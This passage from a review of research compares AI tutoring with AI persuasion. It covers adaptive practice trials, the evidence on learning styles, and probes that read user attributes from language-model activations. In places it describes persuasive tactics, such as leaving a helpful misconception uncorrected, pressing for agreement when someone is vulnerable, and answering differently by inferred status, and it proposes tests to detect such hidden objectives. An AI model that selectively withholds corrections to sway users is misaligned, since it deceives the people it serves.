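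Tutoring clearly suffers when a chatbot ignores those messages. *EduWild* (2026), an analysis of chatbots that teachers had configured, describes bots that start explaining before finding out what the student knows. In one example, a bot uses limits to explain division to a student who has never seen a fraction. In another, a student writes "I still don't get it," and the bot repeats the same explanation. A tutor could avoid both failures with a rough idea of the student's level and attention to the latest message, without having to identify which of 55 misconceptions the student has.

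### Tutoring and persuasion in the same equations

Chung and colleagues describe the choice of practice problems as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions when the true state is hidden and each action brings only indirect evidence about it. Persuasion fits the same framework. Let *s* be the listener's hidden mental state, and let b(s) be the speaker's estimate of how likely each possible state is. The speaker sends a message *m*, receives a reply *r*, and updates the estimate in two steps:

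b′(s) ∝ P(r | s, m) × b(s)

b_next(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, m) × b′(s)

The first step treats the reply as evidence, as when the correct Lisp answer raised the estimate from 0.4 to 0.75. The second allows for the possibility that the message changed the listener, as when the chance of learning raised the estimate to 0.79. The speaker then chooses further messages to maximize the expected value of an objective, U(s).

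A tutor's U(s) measures how closely the student's understanding matches a correct account of the subject, while a persuader's U(s) measures how strongly the listener believes a chosen claim, whether or not it is true.

| Part | Tutor | Persuader | Could both use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate, b(s) | What the student knows and has wrong | What the listener believes, and why | Yes, for the facts that both need |
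| Prediction of response | Will the next answer be correct? | How far will the listener's opinion move? | Partly: both must predict how the message will be understood |
| Choice of message | The one that should most improve understanding | The one that should most increase belief in the claim | The search method, but not the objective |

Existing tutoring and persuasion systems already resemble each other in this way. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a model of students' answers to predict whether a tutor's next message will get a correct reply. The reward model in the British experiments scored candidate replies by how far they were predicted to move a participant's opinion. A developer could replace only the predictor and keep the software that writes and compares candidates. The tutor would then work just as well without a predictor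 trained on opinion change. But a general-purpose chatbot may do all of this inside one network, with no separate predictor to remove.

Tutors and persuaders can also send different messages based on the same estimate of what someone knows, solely because their objectives differ. Suppose a model detects that the farmer from the carbon-tax example doesn't know that some schemes return the revenue to households. A tutor would explain the rebate and add that people who burn a lot of diesel could still lose money overall. A persuader who wants her support would explain only the rebate.

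### Which facts teaching and persuasion use

The table lists the main things a model might infer about a person. The persuasion column shows how a persuader could use each one, even where experiments have found little benefit.

| Inferred fact | Use in teaching | Use in persuasion | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Choosing where to start and which words to explain | Avoiding arguments the person can't follow, or leaving out facts they won't miss | Both, but teaching needs it most |
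| Misconception | Correcting the idea behind a wrong answer | Correcting it if it hurts the case, and leaving it alone if it helps | Both |
| Goal | Choosing examples, and deciding how far to go | Presenting the claim as a way to get what the person wants | Both |
| Emotion | Slowing down when the student is lost or frustrated | Softening the tone, or pressing for agreement at a weak moment | Both |
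| Identity | Seldom needed, apart from age and language | Assuming the views of a group, or choosing a source the person trusts | Mostly persuasion |
| Values | Rarely needed in math or science, sometimes in ethics or politics | Choosing which consequences to mention | Mostly persuasion |

Emotion detection is hard to classify as either a tutoring ability or a persuasive one. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang and Alghowinem, 2025) used three language models to label students' emotions during tutoring. Confusion and curiosity were common, and frustration was less so. Detecting confusion helps a tutor decide when to go back a step, but a salesperson could use the same signal to close a deal before the customer works out what is wrong with it.

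Most tutors would find it easier to do without information about a student's identity and values. Some of the stable traits a tutor might infer are also doubtful. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tests whether models can infer a student's learning style from short chats, and recommends treating such profiles as uncertain signals. Hiding identity might not weaken persuasion much, since demographic facts added little in most of the experiments on tailored messages and live conversations. Values may matter more. In MindGames, o3 did far better against the bot when it could see what the bot knew and valued, although the experiment didn't test knowledge and values separately.

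Misconceptions are the hardest case for separating tutoring from persuasion. The objection about steel in the Twin Towers example is both a stated reason for a false belief and a misconception. A learner model like AdaTutor's might record it as "steel has to melt before a building can fall." A persuader arguing against the conspiracy theory would need the same entry, so hiding it from the persuader would also hide it from the physics tutor.

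The overlap covers only some of the reasons people give. The farmer is right that she burns a lot of diesel at harvest, so a tutor has nothing to correct. Someone who opposes a tax because they care more about low prices than about the climate hasn't made a factual mistake either. A persuader would want to know both reasons, but a tutor explaining how the tax works could often do without them. A system that hid these reasons and left misconceptions visible would have to decide which of a person's reasons were factually wrong, but people often mix facts and values in the same sentence.

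How a model treats a user's errors might reveal its objective even when the information it has about the user doesn't. Suppose a voter supports a carbon tax because he wrongly thinks the money will go to hospitals. A tutor would correct him, but a persuader who favored the tax would have a reason to say nothing. Researchers could present a model with equally clear misconceptions, some that help a claim and some that hurt it, and compare how often it corrects each kind. If it corrected the ones that hurt the claim much more often, that would suggest it was trying to win support for the claim. This test wouldn't require hiding any information about the user from the model.

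## Trials of teaching and explanation adapted to the person

A learner model can accurately estimate what a student knows without affecting how much the student learns. To measure its effect on learning, researchers have to keep the tutor the same and vary only whether it uses the estimate, much as the British experiments varied whether a chatbot received a profile. Few studies come close to doing this. In the review by Adak and colleagues, only 9 of 88 studies estimated what learners knew, used an explicit strategy to adapt the teaching to that estimate, and then measured how the learners did.

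### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues ran the best test so far. In the first half of 2025, students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course that ended in a handwritten exam without devices. Everyone watched the same lectures and could ask the same GPT-4o chatbot for hints. A randomly chosen half got the practice problems in each module in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, a separate program chose the difficulty of each new problem based on its estimate of how well the student had mastered the module. Both groups usually did 15 problems per module, including at least two at each of the three higher difficulty levels.

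Unlike Bayesian knowledge tracing, the Taipei program measured mastery on a continuous scale. It estimated *E*, the number of serious attempts a student would need to solve an easy problem, and assumed that each problem solved lowers it:

E_next = c + (E − c) × exp(−s × (1.2 + a))

Problem difficulty, *a*, runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). *E* falls toward *c*, its lowest possible value for this student, at a speed set by *s*. The researchers assumed that harder problems make *E* fall faster.

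After each problem, a language model read the successive versions of the student's code and counted the attempts that changed the logic. In the program's model, this count averaged 0.9 × E × (1 + a), with some random variation. Another language model used the chats at the start of each module, along with earlier code edits and solving times, to predict whether the student would learn quickly or slowly.

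The program couldn't observe *c* or *s*, so it used a particle filter, which keeps a list of possible students with different values and gives more weight to those whose predictions better match what the real student does. Suppose the list has only a fast learner (s = 0.5) and a slow one (s = 0.1), with equal weights. Both start at four attempts and can get down to one. After an easy problem, *E* should be about 2.6 for the fast learner and 3.7 for the slow one. If the real student then solves the problem in a single serious attempt, a result with a probability of 0.22 for the fast learner and 0.12 for the slow one, the weight on "fast" rises from 50 to 64 percent.

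The program then chose the difficulty of the next problem. The researchers had decided how difficult a problem should be at each stage of progress, and a choice earned 1 point for matching that level and 0.75 for missing it by one. In the example, a fast learner should now get a medium problem and a slow learner another easy one. A medium problem has an expected score of 0.91 and an easy one 0.84, so a program that considered only the next problem would choose medium. The actual program simulated 50 possible futures of ten problems for each difficulty level, chose the level with the best average total, and repeated the calculation after the next answer.

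### What adaptive sequencing achieved

Adaptive sequencing raised exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, or 3.6 points on the exam's 100-point scale. The other group averaged 31.8 points.

| Students compared | Gain in standard deviations | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample (770 students) | 0.16, or 0.15 after adjustment | 0.03 |
| Main sample plus 154 seniors | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Beginners in Python | 0.22 | 0.01 |
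| Students with some Python experience | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Less selective schools | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| More selective schools | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Chung and colleagues left out the seniors because the adaptive program wasn't running for the first half of their shortened course. That is a good reason, but the main result depends on this exclusion. The differences between subgroups are also uncertain. For example, the gap between beginners and experienced students had a P-value of 0.07.

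The researchers equate the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling, based on how much students usually improve in a year. This probably overstates the program's benefit, since scores on an exam written for one course are easier to raise than general skills. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered, and a certificate they could use in college applications gave them an extra reason to work. Less motivated classes might respond differently.

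Students with the adaptive sequence spent more time practicing and made more attempts, although they completed about the same number of problems. Either the extra time or the extra attempts could statistically account for nearly all of the gain. But nobody assigned students to spend more time, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the trial itself.

Harder problems also take more attempts. In simulations, the adaptive sequence had an average difficulty of 2.7 out of 3, and the fixed one 0.8. The gap in the real course was probably smaller, but the adaptive group did get harder problems on average. Harder problems might have helped any student, whether or not a program had estimated what that student knew. Chung and colleagues argue against this using a pilot study in which difficulty varied at random and harder problems didn't clearly raise scores, but that analysis had only 28 students.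 A more convincing test would give some students the sequence that the program had chosen for somebody else. If they learned just as much as students given their own sequences, modeling each student wouldn't explain the benefit.

Earlier results are also a reason for caution. Chung and colleagues list 31 previous comparisons of adaptive learning systems with alternatives, and classify 14 as finding a significant benefit, 12 as finding none and 5 as having mixed results. In many of those that found a benefit, the adaptive system was compared with a weak alternative, such as problems in random order, or came with extra support, such as teacher training.

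### Where the useful information was

The Taipei learner model was separate from the chatbot. For each question, the chatbot received the student's message, the current problem, its difficulty and a sample solution, but not the model's estimate of the student's mastery. That estimate was used only to select one of four difficulty levels. A persuader who obtained it would learn little more than roughly how many attempts a teenager needs to solve a Python exercise.

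This is an example of separation by design. A company could keep such a program in its lessons and give its chatbot no profile or memory. Chung and colleagues also randomly assigned the chatbot one of three teaching styles and found no meaningful difference in exam scores. In this course, choosing the problem seems to have mattered more than how the chatbot discussed it.

The program may have used some personal background for its starting estimates. The paper's main text mentions a survey as one of the inputs, and the students' baseline survey covered gender, parents' education and programming experience. But the detailed list of inputs includes only behavior on the platform.

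The trial also left the chatbot able to read everything students typed to it, and the program depended partly on a language model reading students' work. Simulations suggest that the program could have done nearly as well without the chats. When its starting estimate left out the evidence that language models had extracted from chats and code edits, the planning score fell only from 0.942 to 0.935. Perfect knowledge of the student scored 0.982. But the simulated students followed the program's own equations, which real students might not.

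### Adapting to traits and adapting to knowledge

The theory of learning styles is education's version of trait-based targeting. According to the theory, a "visual" learner should get diagrams and a "verbal" learner should get words. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, described the evidence needed to support it. Researchers would sort students by style, randomly assign each to a teaching method, and give everyone the same test. Different methods would have to work best for different groups, which is the same condition that targeted messages have to meet. Pashler and colleagues found hardly any studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the theory.

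*Is it really a neuromyth?*, a later meta-analysis by Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), found slightly more support for the theory. Matching had an average benefit of 0.31 standard deviations, but only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the required pattern, in which learners of each style did better with the method matched to it. The paper concluded that the benefit was too small and too infrequent to justify adopting the practice widely. Targeting ads by personality has a similarly mixed record.

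Prior knowledge meets the standard much better. In the expertise reversal effect, which Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues named in 2003, help that suits novices gets in the way of people who know more. A novice learning to solve equations may benefit from a fully worked solution, because searching for each step would take all their attention. Someone who can already solve the equation would have to read steps they don't need, and would learn more from trying a new problem. A meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) found that novices did about 0.5 standard deviations better with more assistance, while more knowledgeable learners did about 0.4 worse.

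In a class divided equally between the two groups, giving each group the right amount of help would therefore beat giving everyone a lot of help by about 0.2 standard deviations, and giving everyone little help by about 0.25. The tutor would only need to know roughly which group each student is in, which it could find out by setting a problem and looking at the answer. It would not need to know the student's age, sex or personality.

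The Taipei results only partly fit this picture. A fixed sequence that began with easy problems should have held back the experienced students, yet they gained nothing from the adaptive one. Perhaps they worked through the easy problems so fast that the fixed sequence barely held them back.

Different kinds of help may also suit different people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found, in exploratory analyses, that concise explanations by experts helped people who had performed better at the start. A worked solution may spare a novice some effort, while an explanation of the general rule may be useful only to someone who knows enough to apply it.

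### How far the parallel with persuasion holds

In persuasion, matching a message to someone's traits added little, while answering their stated reasons looked more promising. If teaching worked the same way, explaining a student's own mistake should help more than a generic explanation. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested this with 400 American adults who couldn't yet write an equation from a description of a fence.

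One practice problem involved a rectangular yard, 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needed no fence. The correct equation was 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but one participant wrote x + 2y = 500, removing a whole side for the gate. After each of three problems, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also got a prewritten explanation, and a third got that explanation plus a few sentences by Gemini 3.5 Flash about each person's own error. A fourth group talked with a Gemini tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions, such as whether the gate took up the entire side.

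Explaining people's own errors produced no detectable gain over the generic explanation. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed a modest benefit. The generic explanation may also have covered most of the mistakes people made, just as a good fact sheet might answer most readers' objections.

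People who got the guiding questions scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practice problems than people who got either kind of explanation (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.048). They did no better on the two questions that went beyond the practiced skills. They also spent 13 minutes practicing instead of about 7, so extra practice might explain the gain. No group got a fixed list of guiding questions, which might have helped just as much as questions adapted to each reply.

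The parallel between persuasion and teaching therefore holds fairly well for adapting to people's traits and less well for adapting to what they say. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message answering the believer's reasons had most of the effect of a full conversation. In the fence experiment, a single explanation of the person's error had no measurable advantage, and people did better when they had to correct the error themselves. One possible reason is that a single good argument can change someone's mind about a claim, while learning a skill takes practice. If so, limiting a model to one reply might harm tutoring more than persuasion.

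### Tutors with student information removed

A model of the learner helps only if the tutor acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that many language models can do this in a simple game. A learner moves down a network of linked points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one link. If the learner passed by a point worth 8 to reach one worth 2, it probably didn't know the link to the 8. A teacher who only looks for the link with the biggest rewards may reveal one that the learner already knows.

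Most of the models chose links as if they had worked out from the route what the learner was missing. Rules that ignored the learner explained their choices less well. Asking the models, before they taught, to mark three links the learner probably didn't know did not reliably improve their later choices, although the same exercise had helped people. These results are compatible with o3's in MindGames, because o3 had to ask for information, while these models received the route automatically.

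Results from real lessons are less encouraging. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 short scenes in which children solved equations with a parent's help. They asked three models to suggest what the parent should say, then removed one kind of information at a time, such as the child's mistakes or the skills involved. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information produced a significant change, when Llama3-70B was not given the mistakes, and one such result in 15 tests could easily be chance.

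The experiment may also have underestimated the models. The researchers compared each change with the differences between replies shuffled across all 75 scenes, so a model could adapt noticeably within a scene and still fail the test. The prompts also kept the chat between parent and child, which sometimes revealed the mistake anyway. All three models date from 2024.

Khan Academy has tested the same question on students using its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that gave the tutor more information about the student in some conversations than in others. The main measure of learning was whether students who then tried another problem without help got it right.

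| Information added | Change in the tutor's behavior | Correct answers on the next problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the current skill | Gave away the final answer 55% less often | No significant change reported |
| Mastery of earlier skills, plus instructions to review weak ones and show a worked example | Not reported | +2.7% (0.3% to 5.2%) |
| Recent attempts at the exercise | Not reported | +3.4% (−0.4% to 7.2%) |

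So information about students can greatly change a tutor's behavior without clearly changing what students learn. The tutor was also instructed to tailor its style, which may explain some or all of the change in behavior. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 cut answer-giving by 97 percent without any added information about students. The gain in the middle row might come from the worked example, which could have helped students even if the tutor had no information about their earlier skills.

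Other teams have removed or replaced parts of a tutor and scored the quality of its replies, rather than how much people learned. *DeepTutor* (2026) reports that removing the learner profile most hurt the scores for personalization and fit, which is nearly true by definition. In *RegulaTutor* (2026), replacing an adaptive teaching policy with a fixed one lowered the teaching score from 3.34 to 3.20.

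### Explanations fitted to the reader

A model with no profile of the reader can still adapt its explanation when the reader is lost. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) compared the readability of a model's explanations before and after people signaled that they hadn't understood. On average, explanations of sleep became about 15 percent simpler and those of black holes about 14 percent simpler, but explanations of the board game Quarto became 38 percent more complex. These averages come from only 14 conversations, so the differences between topics may be due to chance.

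Google researchers found in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) that simpler text can improve understanding. They randomly gave 4,563 people either original texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance or versions that a language model had simplified, then tested their comprehension. The benefit didn't depend on whether people could look back at the text while answering.

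But everyone in the simplified group who read about a given topic got the same text, so the experiment supports writing for a typical reader, which requires no information about the individual. To find out what adapting the text to each person adds, researchers would have to give some people a version written for their own level and others a version written for someone else's, then test both groups. None of the experiments here did that, and the expertise reversal effect is only indirect evidence that adapting the text would matter.

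Neither readers' opinions nor another model's ratings can replace such a test. In the fence experiment, people rated feedback with an explanation 0.45 standard deviations more effective than the bare answer, but they didn't reliably score higher with it. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, the explanations that language models rated more highly gave people no advantage over learning alone, possibly because those explanations were too long for a simple task.

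### Why a trial without a tutor doesn't help

Many trials compare an AI tutor with no tutor. They measure only the combined effect of everything the tutoring includes, such as extra practice, explanations, encouragement and information about the student. *StudentBench* (2026), for example, compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Both kinds of tutor had seen the student's mistakes on an earlier test, so the comparison can't show whether seeing them improved the teaching. Adding a group whose AI tutor hadn't seen the mistakes would test this.

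*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, has a more informative design. It randomized AI help separately from a rule that made students show mastery before moving on, so researchers can measure what the rule adds with and without a chatbot. But the rule needs only a record of students' answers, so its effect provides little evidence about the value of a more detailed learner model.

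## Measurements of user information inside language models

The Taipei course kept its estimate of each student in a separate program that researchers could inspect. A general-purpose chatbot has no such program, so any estimate it makes of who its user is or what they know must be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the conversation. Researchers have looked for such estimates there, partly to find out what a restriction on user information would have to remove.

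### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and a series of layers then updates the list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. The activations for the last token of a message can reflect the whole conversation up to that point.

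No single activation stands for the user's age, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads an attribute from many activations at once. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)))

Suppose a model had only two activations, 1.5 and 1.0, and a probe for "child" had the weights 2 and −1. The weighted sum would be 2, so the probe would estimate an 88 percent chance that the user is a child.

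Training a probe changes the probe's weights but not the language model's. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. Researchers can also use the probe's weights as a steering direction, adding a multiple of them to the model's activations while it writes to see whether the answer changes.

### The dashboard study

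The claim that chatbots carry an internal "user model" goes back mainly to Chen, Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They looked for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama-2-Chat-13B.

The researchers couldn't find real conversations with suitable labels, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 synthetic ones. One prompt asked for a conversation with a male user and told the model to make the conversation reflect the user's gender. The researchers then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is," and trained probes on the activations at its last token. These "reading" probes chose the right category in 94 to 98 percent of the conversations held back for testing. Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer,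 which the researchers took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the wording.

The researchers trained a second set of probes, the "control" probes, at the end of the user's last message to steer the model. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and steered the model toward each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right groups 93 to 100 percent of the time. In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

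The control probes detected user attributes slightly less accurately than the reading probes but were better at changing the model's answers.

The team also built a dashboard that displayed the four estimates beside the chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it, most with a background in science or technology. They liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers.

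### What the words already reveal

In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg trained a classifier on the invented conversations to check how well the same attributes could be guessed without a language model. The classifier used only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters.

| Attribute | Word patterns (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
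| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes did no better than word patterns, within the margin of error, and the control probes did slightly worse. A model could therefore produce the published scores even if its activations encoded only the user's words and no inferences about the user.

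But a model that had worked out every user's age correctly would also score about 0.98, because word patterns alone leave almost no room for improvement. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show whether the model has worked out users' ages.

Some of the word patterns came from the models that wrote the conversations rather than from the types of user they were playing. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

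Some probes pass Garg's test. In another well-known study, researchers trained probes on true and false statements about which of two numbers was larger, then tested whether the probes could tell true from false Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while predictions based on word patterns were no better than chance.

A similar test for user attributes would need conversations with enough evidence to identify the attribute, but without words the probe could have learned to associate with it. For example, one user might mention being eleven when the Berlin Wall fell, and another being eleven when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The first would now be in their late forties and the second a teenager. A probe that had encountered neither event in training could tell these users apart only if the model had inferred something about their ages.

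Garg's reanalysis didn't cover the steering experiments, which still show that pushing a model's activations in certain directions changes its answers. But pushing them toward the kind of language that surrounds children might produce childish answers even in a model that doesn't normally estimate anyone's age.

### Stated identities and stereotyped tastes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already separated what users say about themselves from what could be inferred from their tastes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes only on introductions, such as a user saying they were 16 or giving no personal information. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

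When simulated users stated no race but mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, Gemma's probe labeled 98.8 percent of them Asian by the end of the conversation, compared with 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. When the users asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 percent of answers. Indirect questions revealed more, as when Llama, after one such conversation, wrote a story about a festival in the user's own culture that featured Korean street food and K-pop.

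Stating an identity helped but didn't always override the stereotypes. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with a different gender, Llama's probe assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time.

This design avoids much of the problem that Garg found, because the probes' training data never mentioned miso soup. But the templates always described the user's own tastes and traits, so the probes may have detected the topic of Asian food rather than an inference by the model that the user was Asian. The age probes for Gemma and Llama also drifted toward "child" in neutral conversations with no stated age.

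### Topics as stand-ins for demographics

Real conversations contain much weaker clues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 chatbot conversations with people who had reported their own demographics. Probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B usually did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. Their best F1 scores were around 0.7 when the probe had to choose between two equally common groups, and around 0.4 with all the groups included.

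The team also asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to state each user's demographics. In five of seven categories, all except gender and English proficiency, it did no better than a rule that always picked the most common group. The probes also did best on English proficiency, which describes what a person can follow as much as who they are.

The researchers then added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of the conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and never by more than $883. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000.

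Topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for work. Gemma's recommendations to two people from the same demographic group differed by an average of $1,483 if they had discussed the same topic and $1,677 if they had discussed different ones. Belonging to different groups added only $4 to $25 to the difference.

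Topics can partly stand in for demographics because different groups talk about different things. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. But adding topic to the statistical model typically reduced the estimated influence of demographic features by only about 15 percent.

If topics have this effect, hiding a user's age won't stop a model from treating younger people differently. The topics of old chats might also explain some of the slant in CITP's audit of ChatGPT.

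### Readable, used and represented

Information can be readable, used, or represented as a fact about the user, and evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a farmer might write that she burns a lot of diesel at harvest. Her occupation is readable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations, and the word "harvest" might be enough for that. It is used if changing only that information changes the reply.

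A language model represents a user as a farmer only if its activations distinguish a user who farms from one who is writing about farms. The same activation pattern should appear whether the user mentions her harvest, her tractor loan or her job title, but not when she describes her neighbor's harvest. The pattern should also affect the model's later answers on other subjects, such as her pension.

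Philosophers disagree about what it takes for information inside a model to count as a representation. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding holds that the system must use the information for its task, and that it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. The paper drops the second condition. Errors are still useful as a test. If a model mistook a retired physicist for a child and gave her a child's explanation, the mistaken estimate would explain the answer.

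*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, past chats and explicit labels as signals of a user's group, and found that studies using different signals can reach different conclusions. This is evidence against the model using a single estimate of the user, because signals that all fed into one estimate should push its answers in similar directions.

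Recognizing a group and stereotyping it may also rely on different parts of a model. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making it worse at recognizing the demographics associated with names.

### A causal definition

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, define implicit personalization in terms of use. A model infers a user's background, *B*, from the way they write and tailors its response, *Y*, to it. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

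P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

The "do" means that someone sets the user's background while keeping the question's meaning fixed, instead of comparing people whose backgrounds happen to differ. The comparison covers the full range of possible answers because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests a brown ball, and "colour" suggests a black and white one. If a model answers "brown" 90 percent of the time with "color" and 30 percent of the time with "colour", the two distributions differ, so the model is personalizing.

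Nobody could set *B* directly inside the model, so Jin and colleagues proposed an indirect intervention. They rewrite a question in the style of another background, keep its meaning, and compare the two answers. The comparison shows whether clues to a user's background change the answer, but it can't establish that the model inferred a background along the way. The model might have learned to associate "color" directly with "brown" because many American texts contain both words.

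The definition also separates personalization from the effect of a topic. A model may recommend different salaries after conversations about luxury travel and job hunting, but that difference isn't enough to show that the model inferred anything about the user, because the topics themselves could have caused it.

Jin and colleagues judge implicit personalization case by case. They consider the football answer helpful but object to a model that gives students from different socioeconomic backgrounds answers of different quality.

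### What the user knows

Most of this research concerns who the user is, but what the user knows matters more for teaching. The closest measurement of that so far is a scale from novice to expert. To build it, Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, averaged the activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. Adding the resulting vector to the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B made their answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier to read. In nearly every profession tested, users also scored higher on this scale when they said they worked in the field they were asking about.

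The scale reflects more than knowledge. Adults scored higher than children, which is reasonable, but a stated income also affected how hard the answers were to read, even though income is poor evidence of whether someone can program. The scale also applies to people other than the user. When Gemma-2-2B judged job candidates from their resumes, adding the vector raised the share it would hire from 50 to 75 percent, and subtracting the vector lowered the share to 25 percent. The vector may therefore represent competence in general.

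It is also far cruder than a learner model, because a single scale can't record a particular misconception.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of even this scale. Seven small models agreed with a user's wrong answer 64 percent of the time on average, and whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. In the two models the team examined internally, the activations for different levels of expertise largely overlapped. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that this study tested descriptions of skill, and that a recognized role, such as board-certified physician, has more influence. The task may also matter, because the models could reply only with a letter from A to D and so could not make an explanation simpler or more technical.

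Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, steered models' activations with statements of knowledge, such as "I understand game development," combined with instructions about style. The resulting explanations suited groups such as game developers and philosophers better than explanations produced by prompting. This shows that developers can add such information to a model's activations, but not that the model infers it from ordinary conversation.

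Probes for a person's ability can fail in the same way as probes for identity. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, but the probes did not generalize to other collections of essays. They may have learned features of the collection they were trained on instead of proficiency.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that linear probes can read another agent's beliefs from a model's activations. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), reports that changing such activations changes a model's answers on theory-of-mind tests, so the model uses them on those tests. Both findings concern the beliefs of characters in test questions rather than those of the user.

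In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether persuasion was succeeding, which strategy the persuader was using, and the listener's personality. They had no probe for what the listener knew. In one conversation, the agreeableness reading dropped sharply when the listener asked a clarifying question. The researchers suggest that the probe may register a request for information as resistance. A tutor would treat the same question as evidence of what the person hasn't understood. The model was processing other people's conversations, so the results don't show that a persuading model uses any of this information.

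No study has tested whether a model's representation of what its user knows overlaps with the representations it uses to persuade. A test could start with conversations in which some users know that a carbon tax can return its revenue to households and others don't. Researchers would look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups even when the users' wording doesn't reveal what they know. They would then steer the model toward "doesn't know" while it writes a lesson about the tax, and again while it writes an appeal for support. If both texts changed, teaching and persuasion would both rely on that representation, and removing it would probably affect both. If only the lesson changed, engineers might be able to remove whatever the appeal relied on and leave the lesson intact.

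## Keeping user information away from the model

Developers can restrict a model by keeping facts about the user out of the text it receives. This doesn't require finding or changing anything inside the model, so it works even with closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read. But people reveal a great deal about themselves in ordinary messages.

### What ordinary text gives away

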